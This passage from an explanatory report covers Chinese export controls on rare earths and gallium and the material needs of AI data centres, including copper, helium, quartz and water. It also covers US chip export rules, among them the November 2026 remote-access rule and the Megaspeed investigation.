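Both suspensions began in November 2025, after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, and were originally set to last a year. On 9 November 2026 the Ministry of Commerce extended the pause on the October rules by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Two weeks later it did the same for the ban on gallium and related materials, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

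The April 2025 licensing rules cover the rare earths that matter most for magnets and etching machines, and the truce has never suspended them. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), a newsletter article, lists the five elements that the October rules added: holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium.

### Rules for goods made abroad

The October 2025 rules also applied to companies outside China. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to sell certain goods, such as magnets, to a third country if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the goods' value or if it had made them with Chinese rare-earth technology. For example, a Japanese company selling a $100 magnet to ASML would have had to apply for a licence if the magnet contained ten cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium.

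Under a separate clause of the ministry's notice, officials would decide case by case whether to allow exports of goods for making processors at 14 nm or below, memory chips with 256 or more layers, or the machines and materials needed for either. The same rule applied to goods for AI research with potential military uses. The processor limit covers every leading AI chip, but the memory limit covers only flash storage, because HBM has far fewer layers.

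Case-by-case review would have let Chinese officials delay or refuse supplies to any leading chipmaker without imposing a ban. They have little power to punish a company in the Netherlands or Taiwan directly, so they would enforce the rules mainly by cutting off its future supplies. The United States has long used similar rules to stop foreign companies from selling chips made with American technology.

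The rules on foreign-made goods were due to take effect in December 2025, but the ministry suspended them before then. The International Energy Agency's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) estimates that fully applying the October rules could put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. That is the value of the cars, electronics and other goods that depend on the materials. The loss would be much smaller if companies could still get most of the licences they requested.

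### Prices and shipments

The early controls raised gallium prices even inside China. A kilogram cost $240 there in June 2023 and $420 in October 2024, according to USGS's *Mineral Commodity Summaries* (2025). The licences required exporters to name a final user, which made it hard for foreign traders to rebuild their stocks.

Larger gaps then opened between Chinese and foreign prices. The table compares the IEA's figures for Europe with later ones from Bloomberg that 王 reports.

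| Metal | Foreign price as a multiple of China's, April 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | about 5 | 12 |
| Terbium | about 5 | 8 |
| Dysprosium | about 5 | 20 |
| Yttrium (oxide) | not given | 125 |

Yttrium has become scarce fastest. Its price in Europe reached $1,087 a kilogram in September 2026, about 174 times its level at the end of 2024, according to *中國稀土管制致釺價暴漲174倍 日本供應鏈急尋解方* (吳, 2026). Very little of the metal is sold at such prices, and much of what is sold may be stock from before the controls.

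Suspending a ban has not been enough to restore supply. China paused its ban on gallium sales to the United States in November 2025, but Chinese customs data show no shipments to the country in the following year. China did not approve a shipment until around the time Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, and that shipment was for less than a tonne, according to AsiaOne's *China approves first US gallium shipment since 2023, sources say* (2026).

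China's gallium exports to other countries have also started and stopped, ranging from more than 15 tonnes in October 2025 to three kilograms in April 2026. In May, Japan received six tonnes after a four-month halt, and no other country received any (Nurmamat, 2026: *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension*).

Japan has suffered most from the yttrium controls, after a dispute with China over Taiwan. In the first nine months of 2026 it imported 18 tonnes of yttrium oxide from China, compared with 887 tonnes in the same period of 2025. Purchases from South Korea, the United States and elsewhere replaced some of the loss, but total imports fell by about 70%, to 294 tonnes.

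### Effects on factories

After the April 2025 controls, some carmakers ran their plants below capacity or stopped them temporarily because they lacked rare earths. In February 2026, two North American coating companies told Reuters that they had paused some production because they couldn't get yttrium. One of them kept its remaining stock for large customers such as engine makers and turned away smaller and foreign buyers.

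Mitsui Kinzoku, a Japanese company that makes coating material for chipmaking machines, said in August that it had no yttrium to spare for exports to China. It had planned to buy yttrium in China, process it in Japan and sell the product to Chinese customers. China's controls can therefore hurt its own chip industry, which still needs foreign materials and machines.

The memory maker Kioxia said in November that the shortage had not affected its production. Large manufacturers often hold stocks, as do several of the companies between them and the refinery, so it is hard to tell how soon a shortage might reach the chip factories. *FT* (Наумова, 2026), a summary of a Financial Times report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, said in October that Japan's yttrium would last only a few months. Japan's industry minister denied that supplies were about to run out, but the government keeps the size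 of its reserves secret.

Chipmakers could easily pay the higher price for yttrium. Japan imported roughly 980 tonnes of yttrium oxide in the first nine months of 2025. At the recent European price of about $1,150 a kilogram, those imports would cost $1.1 billion, or about 0.6% of TSMC's expected sales in 2026, and chip toolmakers use only part of them. The danger, as with other cheap inputs, is that chipmakers can't get yttrium at all. They also compete for it with jet engine makers, who need it just as badly and can also afford it.

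If China banned all exports of gallium and germanium, US GDP would fall by $3.4 billion, or about 0.01%, according to a USGS study reported in *China germanium and gallium ban could lead to $3.4B hole*. The study also projected that gallium prices would rise by more than 150%, and outside China they have probably risen by much more. But American companies have gone without Chinese gallium metal for three years and found other sources, which is consistent with the small GDP estimate.

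### How soon other supplies could help

If China withholds a material, other countries can draw on stockpiles first, but these last only months. The IEA estimates that countries other than the main producer could keep emergency stocks of 11 high-risk materials for less than $900 million a year in total. These stocks are hard to build now because China licenses each export and little metal is available elsewhere.

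Recycling already helps with gallium. Since the ban, American buyers have relied more on Canada and Japan, which largely supply recycled or reclaimed metal. Much of this metal comes from wafer makers' scrap. Recycling yttrium is harder because each coated part carries only a thin layer. Toolmakers can use other ceramic coatings, but these generally resist plasma less well, and chipmakers have to test a new coating for a long time before relying on it in a fab.

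New refineries will take until at least 2027 or 2028 to make much difference to yttrium.

| Project | Material | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|
| USA Rare Earth, Colorado | Yttrium oxide | First batch delivered in November 2026, from a demonstration plant |
| Lynas, Malaysia | Yttrium | 2028, though its partner Sojitz hopes for more supply from late 2027 |
| Solvay, France | Mixed rare earths with yttrium, from Brazil | First raw material in 2028 |
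| Shin-Etsu, Japan | Yttrium and 15 other rare earths | Planned, at a cost of at least 35 billion yen |

Shin-Etsu's planned rare earth plant in Japan is meant to supply makers of electric vehicles and chip equipment (Wang, 2026, *Shin-Etsu plans rare earth plant in Japan to counter China supply curbs*). The United States can already meet 42% of its own demand for the two most widely used rare earths. In five years, it will still import nearly a quarter of what it needs, according to Gleason (2026), in *Analysis-China's rare earths dominance to overshadow Trump's talks with Xi*.

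Replacing Chinese gallium may take longer. Companies have announced projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea, but only one or two firms supply the specialised equipment for refining gallium to the highest purity. Gallium and germanium are also by-products, so a zinc or aluminium refinery won't process more ore just because the gallium price has risen, although it can install equipment to recover gallium it now throws away.

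Cost is the other obstacle. The IEA finds that refineries outside the leading country cost 20% to 150% more to build and about 50% more to run. Today's high prices don't solve this, because lenders care what a refinery will earn once it opens, and Chinese exports may have resumed by then. *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026) reports that Wong and White, analysts at the investment firm Sprott, therefore argue for long contracts with a minimum price. The US Department of Defense has guaranteed MP Materials, which owns the only American rare-earth mine, $110 a kilogram for ten years. The company received $8.1 million under this guarantee in the third quarter of 2026.

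Price guarantees cost the government more than grants for the same increase in a refinery's return, but unlike grants, they protect the refinery if Chinese companies cut their prices. In the IEA's analysis of a typical rare-earth refinery, guarantees raise the annual return by 2.4 percentage points and cost the government $18 million a year. Grants raise it by 1.3 points for $3.5 million, which is less than half as much per point.

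### Controls on AI technology

China may also restrict exports of its AI software and know-how. On 16 October 2026 it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which concern models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), a Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model on computers abroad, but foreigners could still use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. In the draft, China exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source releases. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

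Many people outside China use Chinese models. According to Akimitsu, Chinese models with openly available weights accounted for about 66% of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. OpenRouter is only one platform, and its users may prefer cheap open models more than other developers do.

Even so, a ban on releasing model weights would put less pressure on other countries than the metal controls. China can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, so foreigners would lose access only to later versions, and American companies offer alternatives. Chinese developers would also lose foreign customers. A ban on sharing knowledge of how to build large clusters from weaker chips might protect Chinese companies' methods, but it wouldn't reduce the computing power available in the United States.

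### Do the controls deter the United States?

The early controls didn't deter new US chip restrictions. In July 2023, China announced that it would require licences for gallium and germanium exports, and three months later the United States tightened its chip rules. China banned sales of the metals to the United States in December 2024, in response to new US chip controls. The United States then banned H20 sales to China in April 2025.

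China's October 2025 rare-earth rules had a clearer effect. Shortly before China announced them, the US agency BIS had widened its export controls to cover companies owned by those on its restricted lists. BIS suspended that rule in November 2025, when China suspended its October rules. In November 2026 both governments extended their suspensions to 10 January 2027 (Ma, 2026, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*). The matching dates are good evidence of an exchange, but the wider deal also covered tariffs and port fees, so the rare-earth threat may not have been the only reason BIS suspended its rule.

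American companies' losses probably added to the pressure. 王 cites a Reuters report from May 2026 that one large American company was losing hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue a month because it couldn't get a licence for Chinese rare earths, and that the White House took up its case.

But the truce has not ended the main US chip controls, which still bar sales of Nvidia's best chips to China. Trump did allow H200 sales a month after the first truce. That may have been part of the same easing of tensions, though the 25% duty on those chips also gave the United States a financial reason to allow the sales. China seems able to use its metal controls to get a pause in new restrictions, but there is little sign that it can use them to get old ones removed.

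### Does using the controls weaken them?

Each time China cuts off a metal, it gives foreign governments and companies more reason to pay for other supplies. US output of the two main rare earths has more than tripled since Trump returned to office in January 2025. Advanced economies committed about $65 billion of public money to critical minerals in 2025, more than four times as much as in 2023, but have spent only part of it. The G7 countries agreed in June 2026 that by 2030 no country outside the group should supply more than 60% of their rare earths and permanent magnets.

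As with US chip controls, though, countries with a strong reason to build an industry may still be unable to build it quickly. China still produces 99% of new gallium after more than three years of controls. Outside China, rare earth mining is also expanding faster than refining. By 2035, planned refineries there could process only about two-thirds of the rare earths mined there, and planned magnet factories could use only a third, so some of the material might still go to China for processing.

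China can also slow its rivals. Its October 2025 rules covered refining equipment and technology as well as metals, and in June 2026 the government put MP Materials and USA Rare Earth on its export control list. China could also let prices fall. BOFIT cites an Oxford Economics warning that subsidised refineries elsewhere may remain more expensive than Chinese ones, and so need government support for as long as buyers are free to choose Chinese metal.

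Using the export controls probably weakens them, but faster for some materials than for others. China's control over the common magnet metals is already weakening. Its power over yttrium supplies should be greatest before the plants in Malaysia and France start up around 2028, which is also when AI companies most need new chip factories and gas turbines.

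## Will AI run out of any raw material?

AI is very unlikely to exhaust any raw material by 2030, or for decades after that. Shortages can still happen, because mines, refineries and gas plants take years to build, and a war or a storm can shut the ones that exist. Copper is the most likely to cause trouble, though a copper shortage would probably hurt power grids and carmakers more than AI companies, which can afford to pay more.

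### What is in the ground

A mineral's resources are all the deposits that people might one day extract, including some that geologists only suspect exist. Its reserves are the known part that miners could extract at a profit with today's prices and technology. Its annual production is the amount mined in a year.

Reserves grow when prices rise, methods improve or companies explore. Dividing reserves by annual production therefore doesn't show how many years of supply are left, though people often read it that way. The world has 980 million tonnes of copper reserves and mines 23 million tonnes a year, which gives 43 years. But the US Geological Survey put copper reserves at about 280 million tonnes in 1970. Miners have since extracted more than twice that amount, and reserves are now 3.5 times as large as they were then.

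Akimitsu compares reserves with mining and refining, using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) for countries instead of firms.

| Mineral | Reserves, in years of mine output | HHI of reserves | HHI of mining | HHI of refining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 43 | 745 | 1,206 | 2,584 |
| Graphite | 172 | 1,833 | 6,114 | 8,649 |
| Cobalt | 38 | 2,815 | 5,562 | 6,241 |
| Tungsten | 55 | 3,064 | 6,242 | not measured |
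| Rare earths | 218 | 3,394 | 5,054 | 8,100 |

For every material in the table, supply is more concentrated at the refining stage than in the ground. China has 1.3% of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79% of the cobalt. Brazil has about a quarter of the world's reserves of both graphite and rare earths but produces almost none of either. Akimitsu concludes that most of this concentration exists because some countries built refineries and others didn't, and that the others could reduce it by building their own.

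The evidence for the full pattern comes from four minerals, because the study has no refining figure for tungsten. Geology matters too, since China has about half of the world's reserves of tungsten and rare earths, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo has half of those of cobalt. But a country that has never explored thoroughly will report few reserves, so the ore may be more widely spread than the index suggests.

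Gallium, which has no reported reserves, isn't scarce in the ground either. The world's bauxite (aluminium ore) contains over a million tonnes of it, more than a thousand times annual production.

### The metals in an AI chip

*From FLOPs to Footprints* (Falk, Corrêa and colleagues, 2025) uses a chemical analysis of an Nvidia A100, the leading AI chip of 2020, to find out what an AI chip contains. Researchers took the card apart, ground up the pieces and burned off the plastic. They then dissolved small samples in hot acid and heated the solution until each element gave off light at its own wavelengths. They measured the amount of each element by the brightness of its light.

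The card contained 32 elements weighing about 1.5 kilograms in all. Copper made up 1,374 grams of this, and 95% of the copper was in the heat sink, the metal block that draws heat away from the processor.

Falk and colleagues used these weights to estimate how much hardware a training run wears out. If a card lasts one year and does useful work at 35% of its top speed, training GPT-4 would use up about 5,000 cards, containing 7 tonnes of metals that they class as toxic. Nearly all of that is copper. If the cards lasted three years, the total would fall by two thirds.

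The study doesn't estimate the whole industry's use, because Nvidia doesn't publish its shipments. But Epoch AI's estimate of 5.9 million Nvidia chips in 2026, about two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, suggests a total of roughly 9 million. The figures in the table are for 10 million chips, rounded up from that total, on the assumption that each contains as much metal as an A100.

| Element | Grams per card | Tonnes in 10 million cards | World production, tonnes a year | Share |
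|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 1,374 | 13,700 | 23 million | 0.06% |
| Tin | 20 | 203 | about 300,000 | 0.07% |
| Silicon | 13 | 134 | 4.6 million | 0.003% |
| Silver | 0.55 | 5.5 | about 25,000 | 0.02% |
| Palladium | 0.20 | 2.0 | about 200 | 1% |
| Gold | 0.04 | 0.4 | about 3,300 | 0.01% |
| Cobalt | 0.02 | 0.2 | 315,000 | under 0.0001% |

Newer chips are larger than the A100, and some come with more metal around them. Even with ten times as much metal per chip, AI would use less than 1% of the world's output of every material in the table except palladium. Carmakers are the main buyers of palladium, which they use in catalytic converters, and they will need less of it as they sell more electric cars.

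These weights come from a single card. *Life Cycle Assessments of GPUs for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by ADEME, the French environment agency, found that estimates of the A100's impact on mineral and metal resources varied by up to 33%. An error of that size wouldn't matter when the shares are this small.

*The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (2026) attributes nearly all of the metal depletion from making an A100 to the heat sink and the circuit board. A heat sink could use aluminium instead of copper, although aluminium conducts heat less well.

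The analysis has two important gaps. It leaves out materials that factories use up while making the chip, such as helium. It also covers only the card, and a data centre contains far more metal in its wiring and power equipment.

### How much copper do data centres need?

Most of a data centre's copper is in power cables, transformers, cooling equipment and busbars, the thick metal bars that carry large currents. Reliable figures are scarce. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives about 1 kilogram of copper for a standard server and notes how little data there is on AI sites. In an AI server with eight A100 cards, the cards alone contain 11 kilograms of copper in total.

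The copper industry often quotes 27 tonnes of copper per megawatt for a whole site, a figure that comes from an older Microsoft data centre near Chicago. An AI site may need more or less, so the results below are rough.

According to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures, data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, as Marciniak reports, and may use 945 in 2030, as Akimitsu reports. The increase is equal to a constant 60 gigawatts (GW). Data centres rarely draw their full rated power, so it might take 100 GW of new capacity:

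100,000 megawatts × 27 tonnes = 2.7 million tonnes of copper

Over six years that is 450,000 tonnes a year, or 2% of what the world mines.

The IEA projection now looks low, because the AI chips sold in 2026 alone need about 24 GW. If the power demand of AI chips keeps growing 1.8-fold a year, AI will soon need a large share of the copper that mines produce.

| Year | New AI capacity, GW | Copper, million tonnes | Share of 2025 mine output |
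|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 24 | 0.6 | 3% |
| 2028 | 78 | 2.1 | 9% |
| 2030 | 252 | 6.8 | 30% |

Supplying one industry with 30% of the world's mined copper would be very hard, but AI probably won't grow fast enough to need that much, because it would run short of electricity first. At that rate, if the United States kept its current share of AI compute, it would need about 180 GW of the new capacity in 2030, roughly ten times the firm capacity its grid now gains in a year.

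AI companies could also outbid most other buyers. Copper averaged about $13,070 a tonne in the first half of 2026, more than double its 2020 price. At that price, the 27 tonnes used in a megawatt of AI data centre cost about $350,000, out of a total of around $45 million including the computers. If copper doubled in price again, the data centre would cost less than 1% more.

Makers of cables, transformers and electric cars spend a much larger share of their budgets on copper, so they would feel a shortage sooner. The shortage could then affect AI by lengthening the wait for transformers and power lines.

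### Helium and the Iran war

The Iran war cut off a third of the world's helium, which a plant at Ras Laffan in Qatar produces as a by-product of natural gas. The plant shut down after an attack, and Qatar said full recovery would take at least three years, according to 张. It resumed some production in the second half of the year, and a few ships made the dangerous trip through the Strait of Hormuz, but shipments stayed far below their pre-war level.

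Other countries then restricted their helium exports. Russia did so in April (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*), and China imposed a temporary ban on 10 July. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban*, takes the ban as a sign that the Chinese government expected a long shortage.

Taiwan was vulnerable because it had bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases, the group that includes helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). By July, customs data showed that the United States had become the main source of helium for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). US helium exports rose by 70% after the war began. The spot price tripled, and in October helium was trading at $600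 to $1,200 per thousand cubic feet.

Chip output doesn't seem to have fallen. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) put the lost helium supply at about 30% of the world total in November, but the chemist Sophia Hayes knew of no company that had closed a plant. SK Hynix said early in the war that there was "almost no chance" it would be affected. Polar Semiconductor, a US chipmaker, said one of its three suppliers had limited deliveries.

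Chipmakers have good reason to reassure their customers, so sales figures are better evidence than their assurances. Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, when the helium shortage had already lasted months.

If the total supply of helium fell by 30% and chipmakers kept buying their usual amount, about 24% of the old total, everyone else would have 39% less. Chipmakers can afford to outbid other users. The world uses roughly 180 million cubic metres of helium a year, so at $1,200 per thousand cubic feet the chipmakers' share would cost less than $2 billion, about 1% of TSMC's sales.

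A second accident would be more dangerous. According to Polar's president, 40% to 50% of the machines in a chip factory use helium, and the whole line would stop without it. Most American helium comes from a single plant in Wyoming, so Taiwan and South Korea have replaced one concentrated source with another. The US government finished selling its national helium reserve in 2024. In October 2026 it listed helium as a critical material, which makes more federal financing available to producers.

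Neon could replace helium but might cost 10,000 times as much, according to the physicist Moses Chan. Recycling used helium is a better option, though chipmakers need time to install the equipment that captures and cleans it.

Over the very long run, helium is more limited than most metals. It forms underground over millions of years as uranium and thorium decay, and once people release it into the air, they can't recover it at a reasonable cost. Known resources are still about 40 billion cubic metres, enough for over 200 years at the current rate of use. If the world burns less natural gas in later decades, companies may have to extract gas mainly for its helium, and the price of helium would rise.

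### High-purity quartz

Wafer makers melt silicon at more than 1,400°C in a quartz pot called a crucible. Impurities in the quartz would seep into the silicon and spoil the chips, so the crucible has to be extremely pure. Quartz is one of the most common minerals on Earth, but few known deposits are pure enough for this use.

The most important deposit is at Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina, where two companies, Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, run the mines. Most estimates of its share of the world's high-purity quartz range from 70% to 90%.

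Hurricane Helene flooded the area in late September 2024, cut off its electricity and damaged its roads and railway. Both companies stopped work. Sibelco resumed some production and shipments about two weeks later, and The Quartz Corp followed. Crucible and wafer makers had stocks to draw on, and no major chipmaker reported losing output.

The stoppage was too short to show what would happen if the mines closed for a year. Solar panel makers also buy these crucibles, so chipmakers could probably outbid them for what remained. Suppliers could purify quartz from other deposits or make it synthetically, at a higher cost, but wafer makers would have to test the new crucibles before relying on them. A long closure in the next few years could therefore cause a shortage, even though the world has plenty of quartz.

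### Water

Data centres evaporate water for cooling, the power stations that supply them use it to generate electricity, and chip factories wash wafers with it. *The carbon and water footprints of data centers* (2025) estimates that AI's water footprint could have reached 312.5 to 764.6 billion litres in 2025. The higher figure is less than 0.02% of the about 4,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water that people take from rivers, lakes and the ground each year.

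Water is expensive to move over long distances, though, so a small share of the world's supply can still be too much for one town to supply. In February 2024 a Chilean court partly cancelled the approval of a data centre that Google planned in Cerrillos, Santiago. The court required the environmental assessment to consider how climate change would affect the local aquifer. Google withdrew its design and said it would propose one with air cooling.

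Air cooling usually takes more electricity than water cooling, so developers can switch to it only if they can get the extra power. They can also build in wetter places or use treated waste water. Chip factories have less choice, because they need very pure water and can't move, but they recycle much of the water they use. During Taiwan's severe drought in 2021, TSMC brought in water by truck and kept its factories running.

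### The argument over finite limits

The ground contains plenty of metal, so the better argument that physical limits will hold back AI is about the speed and cost of extracting it.

Miners tend to take the richest ore first. The IEA reported in 2025 that the average grade of copper ore (the share that is copper) had fallen by about 40% since 1991. If the grade falls from 1% to 0.6%, a mine must process at least 167 tonnes of ore for each tonne of copper instead of 100, which takes more energy and water and leaves more waste.

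New mines also take a long time to open. Akimitsu cites a typical wait of a decade or more from discovery to first production, including four to five years of construction, so a deposit found today will not supply AI before the mid-2030s. Meanwhile, electric cars, wind farms and power grids need more copper. In its 2025 outlook, the IEA expected existing and planned mines to fall about 30% short of copper demand in 2035.

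AI data centres need about 3% of the world's mined copper in 2026. If their use grew 1.8-fold every year, they would take all of it by about 2032.

The usual reply is that a shortage raises the price, which increases supply and reduces demand. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that the inflation-adjusted prices of five metals, including copper, tin and tungsten, would rise over ten years. Ehrlich lost, but later researchers found that he would have won over many other ten-year periods, so the bet is weak evidence that metals always get cheaper.

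Buyers switch materials when they have a good alternative. Batteries without cobalt rose from about 10% of the electric-car market in 2020 to more than 55% in 2025. But switching can be slow. Analysts long expected copper buyers to move to aluminium once copper cost three times as much. The price ratio has been above 3.5 for most of the past five years, and there has been no general switch.

More often, manufacturers use less of the same material. The amount of rare earths in each product has fallen by nearly 30% since 2010. Data-centre designers can save copper by raising the voltage. At twice the voltage, a cable carries the same power with half the current, so it can be much thinner.

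Recycling helps most with copper, supplying about a third of what the world uses, but recyclers collect less than 5% of old rare-earth magnets. When prices are high, extra scrap can reach the market sooner than metal from a new mine, but the amount depends on how many old buildings, cables and machines people are replacing.

The argument that rising prices prevent shortages is convincing for the total amount of metal, but much less so for the next ten years, because higher prices can't make an undiscovered mine open sooner. The argument from exponential growth shows that AI's use of materials can't keep growing at its present rate, but not that a lack of metal will be what slows it. If the same trend continued, by 2032 AI would use about half as much electricity as the whole world generates today.

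### Outlook for each material

| Material | To 2030 | Later decades |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | High prices; AI can outbid others but may wait longer for grid equipment | The likeliest physical limit, if mines and recycling grow too slowly |
| Helium | Shortages until Qatar recovers; a second large loss could stop some factories | Higher prices if gas production falls; more reuse |
| High-purity quartz | Safe unless Spruce Pine closes for many months | Other deposits and synthetic quartz can replace it |
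| Water | Refused permits and redesigned sites in dry places | More local conflict where the climate gets drier |
| Tungsten and rare earths | Supply depends mainly on Chinese export policy | Enough ore, but few good substitutes and a need for refineries elsewhere |
| Other metals in AI chips | No shortage caused by AI | Palladium could matter if chip output grew many times over |

The outlook for copper is the least certain because it depends on the estimate that AI sites need 27 tonnes per megawatt. If they need 50 tonnes, they would take about 17% of current mine output in 2028, instead of 9%, on the recent growth trend. Other buyers would have to give up far more copper than they do now, and few new mines could open in time.

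## How do trade rules decide where AI data centres are built?

About three-quarters of the world's new AI compute goes to the United States, and US export rules affect where the rest can go. Buyers in some countries need a US licence for advanced chips, while those in others can buy them freely unless the owner or a large user is Chinese. Where buyers don't need a licence, the time it takes to get electricity affects the choice of location more than tariffs, taxes or energy prices do.

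### Location, owner and user

Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving about 18% for all other countries, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The US share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are weaker models.

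The largest sites are even more concentrated. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, counts three Chinese sites among the roughly 60 largest operating or under construction in July. China may have more, because its companies publish little. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats similar data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together seem to have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana.

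American companies also own most of the world's AI compute. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of it at the end of 2025, regardless of where it was located. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's holdings at the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, a quarter of the world total.

The companies that use AI compute often don't own it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs, and so do many Chinese companies. About a tenth of the world's AI compute is in China, but Chinese companies could use about a seventh at the end of 2025, partly because they rented the equivalent of roughly 1 million H100 chips in other countries.

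*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) finds similar gaps across the whole AI supply chain, which it divides into 137 elements. Swiss companies are linked to nine of these, but activity in Switzerland accounts for only one. Vietnamese companies are linked to one, while activity in Vietnam accounts for four. Liu and Turobov point out that neither a headquarters nor a factory gives a government control by itself.

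### From the Diffusion Rule to the May 2026 guidance

The US chip controls of October 2022 depended on location, since they restricted sales to buyers in China. In 2023 BIS extended the licence requirement to more countries, including the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, as Lennart Heim recalls in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. That November it began requiring a licence for sales to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world.

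In its last week in office, the Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with broad exceptions for 18 close allies. Most other countries would each have had a cap equivalent to about 50,000 H100s through 2027, though some approved operators could have exceeded it. Large American cloud companies could have built abroad under a general approval if they kept at least half of their AI compute in the United States and no more than 7% in any one country outside the allied group.

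Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. Chip companies and foreign governments protested, and that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

For the next 18 months BIS left the rule in the regulations but didn't enforce it, which confused exporters. On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, expected the finding to have little practical effect, because the office can't force BIS to act.

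Some exporters also asked whether they could now sell freely to Chinese-owned companies in countries such as Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered on 31 May, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that they still needed a licence, because that requirement predated the Diffusion Rule. Legitimate data centres could keep using the chips they had "until further notice".

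### The November 2026 rule

The guidance didn't stop Chinese companies from renting chips. In 2009 BIS had advised that providing computing power over a network was not an export, because the customer received no hardware or software, and repeated this in 2014. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that US export controls therefore did not bar data centres from renting restricted chips to Chinese customers.

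BIS changed this with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, in any country, that they know will provide a "significant" amount of compute to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million at one data centre. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800:

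12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

For Nvidia's newer B200, the limit is about 300 chips, or roughly four racks. A company can't avoid the limit by splitting its chips among data centres that are networked to share resources and balance their workloads, because BIS counts those chips together, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also applies if an operator takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive.

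With 760 H100s, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, a developer would need just over a year to train a model like Meituan's LongCat 2.0. Under the limit, a developer therefore can't train a leading model at one site, but can still adapt an existing model or serve a modest number of users. To keep renting the equivalent of 1 million H100s without licences, Chinese companies would have to spread them over about 1,300 unconnected data centres.

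Operators that already exceed the limit must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or face restrictions on future chip purchases. BIS will judge applications case by case, so it could still approve some large rentals. It has also exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show a user. ByteDance could use this exemption for its video apps, and US inspectors may find it hard to tell whether the same rented chips also train other models.

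The second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will divert the chips. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if exporters report the sales. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. The rule formally ends the Diffusion Rule and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use TSMC and other foreign factories.

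### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and rented them to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

Wiley reads the old rules as allowing the renting, although Morrison Foerster notes that BIS now makes "contestable" assertions about whether earlier deployments of this kind were legal. Diverting the chips themselves to China without a licence would have been a crime. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began investigating possible diversion in 2024. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. BIS agents inspected a site in Singapore that month, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

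Those are steps in an investigation, and officials have not announced a finding that Megaspeed broke the law. House Democrats also want to know whether Nvidia contacted investigators and whether anyone halted the inquiry. In its statement, the Justice Department did not accuse Nvidia or Commerce officials of wrongdoing.

Trade data offer separate evidence that chips have reached China through Southeast Asia. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, although customs records of the same trade often disagree for innocent reasons.

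### What each region offers

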